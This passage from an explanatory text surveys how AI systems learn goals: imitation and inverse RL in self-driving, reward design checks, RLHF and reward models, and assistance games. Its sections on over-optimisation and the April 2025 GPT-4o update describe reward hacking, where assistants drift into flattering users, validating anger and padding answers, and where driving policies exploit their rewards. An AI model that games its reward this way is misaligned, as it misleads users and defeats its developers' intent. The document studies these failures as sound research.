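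More recordings also don't help if they leave out something the driver knew. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a cloned policy can perform worse than the expert when hidden factors influenced the expert's actions. Suppose drivers pull over when they hear a siren, but the recordings contain only camera images. The policy would learn that drivers sometimes pull over for no visible reason.

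Osa and colleagues recommend that designers choose between cloning and IRL by asking whether a policy or a reward describes the behaviour more simply. They give the example of a robot arm handling objects, where the movements are often easy to copy but it is hard to say which features of the scene matter. For a four-legged robot choosing where to step, a score for stable footholds carries over to new terrain, unlike a record of past footsteps. IRL also makes sense when the system has only video of the expert and no actions to copy.

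In driving, following a lane smoothly is easier to copy than to describe, but "don't hit anything" is easy to write down. A designer knows that crashes are bad without using IRL, and recordings with almost no crashes would provide little evidence of how bad they are. This favours copying ordinary driving and writing a reward for safety.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of recent robotics, cautions that when a cloned policy fails, the cause may be gaps in the data, how much history the policy sees, or new conditions after deployment, rather than imitation itself. It also recommends testing policies on whole tasks, since a policy can have low prediction error on recordings and still drift.

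### What crash rate would a reward accept?

A designer can check what risks a written reward would encourage a car to take before relying on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used RL for driving. For nine of them, published between 2017 and 2020, they could calculate how the reward scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gave a point for every metre of progress, so crashing halfway along a 1-kilometre route scored 501, while staying parked scored 0.

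The other two rewards passed this check, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward preferred it to stay parked. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. One of these rewards was for crossing an intersection. It subtracted 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for getting across. A successful crossing scored about 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until time ran out −1. Solving the equation gives $p = 0.835$, or about five successful crossings per crash. The reward would therefore approve of a car that crashed every 110 metres.

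Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which was for a racing video game, but the other eight were meant for driving.

The errors are also too large to fix with small adjustments. The intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 just to require a crash rate as low as the drunk teenager's.

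Such a large penalty might teach an untrained policy never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. Demonstrations are an obvious way to train that starting policy.

Rewards for good habits can also conflict with safety. At least 13 of the 19 papers used such rewards. One penalised changing lanes, which discouraged the car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight teams that described their design process worked by trial and error, like most practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty study.

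A learned reward would also need such checks. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned driving reward without already knowing the true one.

### Adding a safety reward to imitation

Researchers at the self-driving company Waymo tried a division of labour in which imitation taught normal driving and a simple reward taught safety. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

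$$V^{\pi} + \lambda\,L(\pi).$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the usual total reward, and $L(\pi)$ is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action. $L(\pi)$ rises as the policy becomes more like the human drivers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover well, but in unfamiliar situations the policy depends mainly on the reward.

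The reward contained only two penalties. One began when the car came within a metre of another vehicle and grew as the gap closed. The other began within a metre of the road's edge and grew until the car was a metre past it. The reward included nothing for progress, comfort or traffic rules.

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into 10-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss when one of Waymo's planners drove it in simulation. All the methods worked best when they trained on the 10% of segments that this model rated hardest. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road. The last column gives the distance the car covered as a percentage of the human driver's.

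| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Imitation in simulation (MGAIL) | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| RL with the safety reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Cloning plus RL | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

MGAIL, which is related to IRL, trains a policy in simulation to drive in a way that is hard to tell apart from a person's driving, so it drifts less than cloning does. On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL. Across all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined method, but the gap was about as large as the variation between training runs.

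The combined method also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to crash. If its distance fell as much on the hardest segments as it did overall, its failure rate per mile on those segments was still about 32% lower than MGAIL's. Slower driving therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The safety reward changed the kinds of failures that occurred. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, the combined method clipped objects 8 times, against 16 for MGAIL, and left the road twice, against 8 times for MGAIL. But the reward had no penalty for being in the wrong lane, and the combined method strayed into another lane and crashed 7 times, against none for MGAIL.

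Other vehicles hit the combined method's car in 15 cases and MGAIL's car in 6. Both cars had departed from the recorded drive, but the simulator still replayed everyone else's recorded movements, so a vehicle behind a slower car drove into it where a real driver would have braked. These collisions may reflect flaws in the simulator more than in the policy.

### The weight between the two signals

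Combining the signals means that someone has to choose $\lambda$. Suppose nine in ten drivers pass a parked van with half a metre to spare, and one in ten leaves a full metre. Waymo's reward gives −0.5 for the narrow pass and 0 for the wide one. If passing the van were a single decision, the best policy would leave a full metre with the probability $q$ that maximises

$$-0.5(1-q) + \lambda\left[0.1\ln q + 0.9\ln(1-q)\right].$$

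The car leaves a full metre 17% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 82% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$. The drivers and the reward are the same in both cases, and the designer can't determine from either which value is right.

Lu and colleagues searched over training settings and acknowledge choosing this trade-off heuristically. They also had to balance the collision penalty against the off-road penalty. Adding a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance with little loss of safety, but a large reward made performance worse. A team can compare such results for many weights, but it still has to decide how much more slowly the car should drive to prevent one more crash.

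Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in a currency, which could help with some of these choices. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. Designers could use such values to set the penalty for a crash relative to the cost of a delay, but not to set $\lambda$, because resembling a human driver has no market price.

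### Learning to drive among copies

If imitation is hard to weigh against safety, a designer could leave imitation out and let the car learn by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. Gigaflow, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, used written rewards and no demonstrations to train one policy to control all the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in a simulation. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), it trained for ten days over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 10,000 times the distance in Waymo's recordings, and produced robust policies.

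Gigaflow also varied the weights in its reward during training and gave them to the policy as an input, so the simulated traffic included different kinds of drivers. A designer still has to choose a driving style, but can do so after training.

Self-play fits Go better than driving because a Go move can win even if no person would have played it, whereas a driver who ignores local conventions can cause an accident. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

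In a related test, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies for 100 billion steps of simulated driving, then compared how well they drove among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by a standard rule-based model. More training did not close the gap, so success among copies is weak evidence of success in other traffic. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied rewards as an effective remedy.

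Written rewards can still leave out ordinary rules. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a detailed map of a real city where they hope to deploy the policies. The policies did worse than Gigaflow on standard tests, partly because they exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Recordings of human drivers would have included many stops at stop signs.

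*SPACeR* reintroduces human driving into training by giving policies an extra reward for behaving like a model trained on recordings. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such methods require a second model or tie the policy to recorded behaviour, and trains without demonstrations. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no demonstrations, and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics, goals and rewards. Researchers are still pursuing methods both with and without demonstrations, and designers who use demonstrations to keep a policy close to human driving must again decide how much weight to give them.

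### Copy first, then practise

Many research systems in 2026 use imitation and then RL. *SimWAM* (2026) describes RL as a complement to imitation, because imitation limits a policy to what people demonstrated, and lists several recent systems that add RL. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a driving competition entry, describes a policy that learned from real driving logs to choose among 8,192 candidate paths and then trained in a realistic simulator. Its reward combined progress along the route with staying well aligned. A collision or similar violation subtracted 1 from the reward and ended the drive.

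That reward could still fail Knox and colleagues' first check, since a car that earned more than 1 point before crashing would score higher than one that never moved. The flaw matters less for a policy that already drives, because crashing also forfeits all the reward from the rest of the route. But the check is still worth running, because a policy can learn a smaller version of the same trade-off, such as taking a risky gap to avoid a long wait.

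Other systems combine demonstrations and rewards differently. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the path that a pretrained driving model proposes and uses RL to learn corrections to it. *DriveReward* (2026) replaces the written formula with a learned reward model, and reports safer driving with slightly lower efficiency.

Expert correction has also become more practical because the expert can now be a program. *OPTED* (2026) explains that RL for camera-based driving takes a lot of computation because it needs many practice steps and the simulator has to draw realistic images for each one. *OPTED* therefore uses a teacher that doesn't need those images to correct the camera-based policy in the situations that policy reaches. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines self-play with DAgger for the same reason, and finds that the resulting skills transfer to real-world images after some adaptation.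 The teacher can give corrections for as long as they are needed, but the policy inherits any flaws in the reward used to train the teacher.

Waymo, which carries passengers without a human driver, also uses more than imitation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a shared model behind the driving system, a simulator and a critic, which evaluates driving and supplies feedback for RL. In February, Waymo (2026) presented a simulator that generates camera and laser-sensor data for rare situations its cars have never encountered. This addresses the shortage of emergencies in recordings if the people in the generated scenes behave realistically.

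Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on how serious the crashes were, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These figures cover the whole system, including its sensors and safety checks, so we can't tell from them how much the training method contributed.

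One of those checks works outside the trained policy. In August, Waymo (2026) described a separate onboard system that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Fixed limits like these avoid the weighting problem for whatever they cover, because a path that would cause a collision fails the test however closely it resembles human driving. But designers still have to decide which limits should be absolute, since a car may need to cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree.

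## Chat assistants trained on human judgements

Waymo's engineers could at least write down that crashes are bad. The designers of a chat assistant can write down much less about what they want. Someone who asks how to tell a child about a divorce wants an answer that is accurate, kind and not too long, and nobody has a formula for that. Writing a good answer is also slow, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer.

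The main thing missing for training a chat assistant with reinforcement learning is the reward. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Adding the token to the text gives the next state, so a developer can generate as many practice answers as it can afford. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat each question separately. The reward then doesn't account for how an answer affects the rest of a conversation.

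### From written answers to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has only learned to continue text, and trains it in four steps.

1. **Imitation.** People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to reproduce them. This is behaviour cloning, though language-model developers call it supervised fine-tuning.
2. **Comparison.** The model writes several answers to each question, and people pick the better of two.
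3. **Reward model.** A second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
4. **RL.** The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference in reward:

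$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, raters split evenly. If A's reward is one point higher, 73% of them prefer A, and if it is two points higher, 88% do. Training reverses this calculation and estimates the difference in reward from the raters' choices.

The rule also assumes that all raters share one reward and that their judgements differ only by chance. Suppose 60% of people always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. The estimated reward gap is 0.41 points, the same as if everyone slightly preferred short answers. An assistant that maximises this reward will give short answers to everybody. Liu and colleagues describe models that estimate each rater's reliability or preferences separately, but a developer who uses them still has to decide whose preferences the assistant should serve.

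The fourth step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the imitation model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a question $x$ and answer $y$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the assistant's answer probabilities have changed, and $\tau$ sets the price of changing them. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

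$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

An extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when $\tau = 1$, and 7.4 times as likely when $\tau = 0.5$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, solves this equation for the reward and so can train the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Writing and judging under one formula

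The comparison rule is the formula for drivers choosing between a flat route and a hilly one, applied to two answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of human feedback fit the same pattern. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and better options are more likely:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

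$\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. $C$ contains the two answers on the screen in a comparison, and everything the person could have written in a demonstration. Inverse reward design also fits this model, with $C$ as the set of reward functions the designer might have chosen.

The formula helps explain why judging is easier than writing. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, one worth 3 points and the rest worth nothing, and $\beta$ is 1. A rater comparing the good answer with any other picks it 95% of the time. A writer with the same $\beta$ chooses among all 100 and produces the good answer only 17% of the time.

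When the writer does produce the good answer, though, the demonstration is much stronger evidence than a comparison. Suppose a system initially assigns equal probability to this answer being the good one and to all 100 answers being equally worthless. Seeing someone write the answer raises the probability that it is the good one to 94%, while seeing someone prefer it to one alternative raises that probability only to 66%.

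Real demonstrations are harder to use this way because nobody can add up the rewards of every possible answer. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) avoid this sum in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* by assuming only that a demonstration is better than whatever the system currently does. They found that combining demonstrations with comparisons often worked better than using either alone. Their feedback was simulated, and their tasks did not include chat.

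### What IRL adds to imitation

IRL can learn a reward from the same written answers and then let the assistant practise on answers of its own.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proved that imitating text token by token is a special case of IRL, so a model that has learned to imitate already contains a reward. The paper estimates this reward by comparing the finished model with a copy saved halfway through training. A token earns reward if the finished model assigns it a higher probability than the halfway copy does.

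In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. When Li and colleagues changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, the reward for the wrong digit dropped, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. RL on this reward produced answers that an AI judge preferred to the imitation model's in 55% to 67% of cases, across four models and three benchmarks. Without the halfway copy, every extra token lowers the total reward, so short answers score well, and the trained model lost to plain imitation in 11 of 12 tests.

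In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) learn the reward during training instead. A critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and either picks which is the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns reward when the critic gets it wrong. The demonstrations contain only final answers, so the model has to develop its own reasoning.

| Task and measure | Imitation | IRL from the same answers | RL with a checker |
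|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 24 from four numbers, % correct | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, % correct | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems, % preferred to the expert's | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

Machine-checked rewards did better than IRL in both of the first two rows. Poetry has no such checker. On that task, IRL won four times as often as imitation, although GPT-5 was the judge.

A critic trained only to identify the expert's solutions may learn to recognise the expert's style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) reduces this risk by counting the model's own solutions as good examples if they reach the expert's answer, and by adding errors to expert solutions to make bad examples in the same style. On school mathematics, this raised one model's accuracy from 70.1% to 85.8%. IRL beat imitation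 in seven of nine combinations of model and subject, but this count uses the best of three versions of the method each time, which biases the comparison towards IRL.

IRL still depends on good demonstrations. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, language models had to solve arithmetic problems by calling a series of tools. Maximum entropy IRL, trained on flawed solutions, produced a reward that ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The team's own method, which allows for imperfect demonstrators, reached 70%.

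### What goes wrong when the reward stops learning

Standard RLHF fits a reward model, freezes it, and then trains the assistant as if the reward model's scores were correct. Unlike the robot in the garden, which kept a range of possible values for the flowers, a reward model usually gives a single number that doesn't show how few comparisons support it. After release, a user who objects to an answer may get a better reply, but the objection doesn't change the reward model used to train the assistant.

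A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose an assistant can give a helpful answer worth 1 point, a dull one worth 0 or a flattering one worth −2. The imitation model gives the flattering answer only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Raters therefore see few flattering answers, and the reward model wrongly scores flattering answers at 3 points while scoring the other two correctly.

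On the imitation model's answers, the reward model has an average error of only 0.05 points and ranks 96% of unequal pairs correctly. The table shows the best policy under this reward for different values of $\tau$.

| Training | Helpful (%) | Dull (%) | Flattering (%) | Average score from reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
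| $\tau = 2$ | 60.2 | 36.5 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 65.9 | 24.2 | 9.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 44.7 | 6.0 | 49.3 | 1.93 | −0.54 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 100 | 3.00 | −2.00 |

A little optimisation helps, but more of it makes the assistant worse than it was before RL. The reward model's score rises throughout, and the developer can see only that one of the two averages. With no penalty, the regret is 3 points. Fluri and others have proved that low average error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation concentrates on answers that the reward model gets wrong. The damage comes from those it scores too highly, which may have been rare or absent in the comparisons.

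Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it directly would require people to judge the assistant throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against those. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, in which true quality rises for a while and then often falls as the learned score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Because the gold model only stands in for people, these experiments can't show when real people would start to dislike the answers.

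Reward models can make very simple errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) shows such an error developing. The error was visible because the reward used only eight features of each answer, including its length, topics and helpfulness. The researchers inferred the reward from answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults and children. Longer answers looked more like these demonstrations, so length earned reward. When they froze the reward and ran RL, the assistant's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By then, the reward scored the assistant's answers as more expert-like than GPT-5.1's own in about 92% of pairs.

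An AI judge compared each trained assistant with the original model. The assistant trained only by imitation won 79.0% of the decided comparisons. Adding RL on the frozen reward cut this to 58.1%, so the extra training undid most of the benefit. When the team kept refitting the reward to the assistant's latest answers, its answers stayed near 648 tokens long and its win rate rose to 85.8%.

Removing length from the frozen reward also worked, with a win rate of 83.7%. This fix was possible because someone could read the list of features and identify the one causing the problem. Most reward models are large neural networks and have no such list.

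### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

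None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for flattery before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

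This is good evidence that optimising for approval can make an assistant worse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator found that the model's standing instructions differed before and after the rollback, which could have contributed to the problem.

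More users in the trial would probably not have helped, because they would only have let OpenAI measure more precisely how much people liked the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, adds that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. That is one reason to study assistants that remain uncertain about what each user wants.

### Which remedies work?

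The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons as the assistant changes. In the example above, flattering answers appear in about 2% of pairs from the imitation model but in about three-quarters of pairs with $\tau = 0.5$, so raters who dislike flattery would quickly expose the mistake.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF, with a gold reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds, but it levelled off after about three and never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, though it limited how much the assistant could improve.

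Developers can save money by carefully choosing which pairs of answers raters compare. Liu and colleagues explain that developers learn little from a pair if everyone would choose the same answer. Under the logistic rule, a pair that splits raters evenly provides about five times as much information as an otherwise similar pair that splits them 95 to 5.

Reweighting old comparisons can also make them more useful. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model during training and gives more weight to comparisons of answers that the current assistant is likely to write. This improved both summaries and chat. The method can't help with a kind of answer that nobody has ever compared.

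Limiting how far the assistant departs from the starting policy takes fewer resources, but the best limit depends on the true reward. In the example, $\tau = 2$ improves the assistant and $\tau = 1$ makes it slightly worse, but the developer can't tell from the reward model's score which value helps. Wiliński and colleagues used this kind of penalty in their frozen run, and the answers still more than doubled in length.

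Developers can also limit how long they optimise. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, leaves RL on a learned reward until last for this reason, much as DeepSeek used its reward models only near the end of training. Another precaution is to train several reward models and lower the score wherever they disagree. This would help with answers that few raters had seen, but not with a bias that all the models had learned from the same raters.

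Another approach is to guide the judge with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then learns from an AI judge's choices between pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, although any bias in the judge passes into the reward.

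A rubric, or list of grading criteria, can be more specific, and how developers build it matters. *Writer-R1* (2026) compared two ways of producing rubrics for creative and practical writing. In one, a language model wrote the rubric in a single step. The other first searched for criteria and then combined them. The two-step rubrics led to better writing in all six areas tested. A model trained only to imitate answers chosen with the two-step rubrics beat one trained with the single-step rubrics through both imitation and RL.

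Training an assistant to maximise a judge's scores can make it perform worse than imitation alone, though the evidence is mixed. When Wiliński and colleagues trained their assistant directly on an AI judge's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, its win rate was 73.8%, compared with 79.0% for imitation alone. With a different starting model, the same approach beat both imitation and their own method.

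OpenAI had a written principle against flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave has a section on flattery. The principle had little effect because OpenAI wasn't measuring whether the new model followed it.

### When raters can't tell

Human judgements are most useful when people can recognise a good answer but can't easily write one, or when many different answers would be good. Tone is one example. DeepSeek's results support this. Its model improved sharply at general chat once the final stage of training added reward models, though that stage also included other kinds of RL.

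Demonstrations are better than ratings when the people who can write good answers know more than the people available to judge them. Suppose an assistant gives two answers to a medical question, one correct but hesitant and the other wrong but confident. Raters spot the mistake 10% of the time and choose the correct answer. When they miss it, they choose the confident answer 70% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 63% of comparisons and earns about half a point more reward. Hiring ten times as many raters would only measure this error more precisely, whereas a few doctors could write correct answers for the assistant to learn from.

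If the doctors don't know the answer either, demonstrations fail too. IRL would infer a reward from their mistakes, and an AI judge trained on similar text might make the same mistakes. Where a machine can check the result, as in much of mathematics, the designer can use that check instead of anyone's opinion.

For most advice, the best evidence of its quality is what happens afterwards, but users give a thumbs-up before they can know that. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be delighted with an encouraging reply and regret it six months later, when the rating is already in the training data. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when training the GPT-4o update (quoted in Willison, 2025).

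## Paperclips and staples, a game in which only the human knows the goal

A chat assistant's reward model usually stops learning before anyone uses the assistant, and the raters can't see what it still has to learn. In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning about the goal while it works. The person knows this and can choose actions partly to teach the machine.

### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game in 2016 for two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$, who share one environment. It consists of:

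- a set of states $S$, and a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ and $A^R$;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that gives the probability of each next state, given what both players do;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. Only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Because both players start from the same $P_0$, the human can work out at any point what the robot believes about $\theta$.

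The human teaches and the robot learns only when doing so raises their shared reward, since the rules require neither teaching nor learning.

### One of each

The original example has two turns. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

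Suppose the robot expects the human to act like an expert who ignores it. Such a human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. If the robot sees two staples, its belief about $\theta$ becomes uniform from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. This human makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, and the robot's best reply is then to make 50 of each.

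Now let the true $\theta$ be 0.49, so that staples are worth very slightly more than paperclips.

| Human makes | Value of human's items | Robot replies with | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If the human were acting alone, making two staples would be best. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less, but it changes the robot's reply to one worth 4.10 more.

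The same comparison works for any $\theta$. Two staples lead to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, two paperclips to $92\theta$, and one of each always to 51. One of each is therefore best when

$$51 \ge 92(1-\theta) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \theta \ge \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446, \qquad 51 \ge 92\,\theta \;\Leftrightarrow\; \theta \le \tfrac{51}{92} \approx 0.554.$$

A robot that knows the human plays this way has no reason to change its replies. If the human makes one of each, the robot can now infer that $\theta$ lies between 0.446 and 0.554. The mean is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still the best reply. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

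The example proves that the best demonstration for someone working alone is not always the best one for teaching, even when the learner expects the demonstrator to act as if alone. IRL can therefore misread a cooperative human. If the human makes one of each, an IRL robot concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. This does no harm here, because the robot makes 50 of each anyway. But if the robot next had to choose between 100 paperclips and 100 staples, it would value both at 50 and see no reason to ask which the human prefers, even though asking would add 2.7 on average.

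Signalling helps only slightly in this game. If every $\theta$ is equally likely, the human signals in 11% of games, and the average total rises from 69.0 to 69.3. Signalling too readily can lower the total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a human who makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between a third and two-thirds. That human's average total is 68.1, less than if they had ignored the robot.

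### Showing a robot around

Teaching matters more when the robot has more to learn. In a second test, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and had to navigate on its own. The reward was a weighted sum of features, each strongest at a known point on the grid and weaker further away. Only the human knew the weights. The robot inferred the weights using maximum entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers.

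In an expert demonstration, the human goes straight to the best spot and stays there. The robot learns little from this except where that spot is. If a second area is nearly as good, a robot that starts beside it has no reason to stop there. In an instructive demonstration, the human visits both areas so that the robot learns about the second one too.

To generate such demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the path $\tau$ by

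$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ lists the features collected along the path, so the first term is the reward for that path. The term $\phi_\theta$ gives the features the robot would expect, on average, from people whose weights are $\theta$. The second term penalises a path that differs from that average, because the robot would infer the wrong weights from it. $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will give up to avoid misleading the robot.

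The experiment compared both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 features and with 10. In both cases, the robot had lower regret after the instructive demonstrations and inferred a reward closer to the true one. The advantage was larger with 3 features on two of the three measures, probably because the robot can learn 3 weights from a single path more easily than 10.

The robot also learned best when it expected the human to be good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching. If it expects perfection, many rewards predict the same path, and the human can't tell it which one is right.

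The human in these tests was an algorithm that knew exactly how the robot learned. The results therefore show how much a well-informed teacher can gain, but not whether people teach like this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would teach this way, and warned designers to expect it.

### Why wait until the goal is known?

In both of these examples, the human finished teaching before the robot started work. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues against separating teaching from work. Rohin Shah, its first author, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has one module that works out what the person wants and another that acts on the answer. An assistant does both in a single plan, so when it acts, it can take into account that it will learn more later.

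Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, asks Alice which filling she wants when she gets home, and adds it.

Suppose the crust takes an hour and the filling 15 minutes. A robot that learns first and acts afterwards can either guess the filling now, and be right one time in three, or wait for Alice, and have the pie ready for the oven 75 minutes after she gets home. The assistant has the pie ready 15 minutes after she arrives and always uses the right filling.

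An assistant that plans can also tell which questions can wait. A new household robot whose only task is to learn Alice's reward could reasonably ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint the house, or where she would want to hide if Martians landed, since each answer would reveal something about her reward. An assistant that knows it will be cooking tonight asks about dinner and leaves the question about Martians until a landing looks likely. The robot in the garden reasoned in a similar way when it found that asking about flowers was worth nothing if it could take a 3-minute detour instead.

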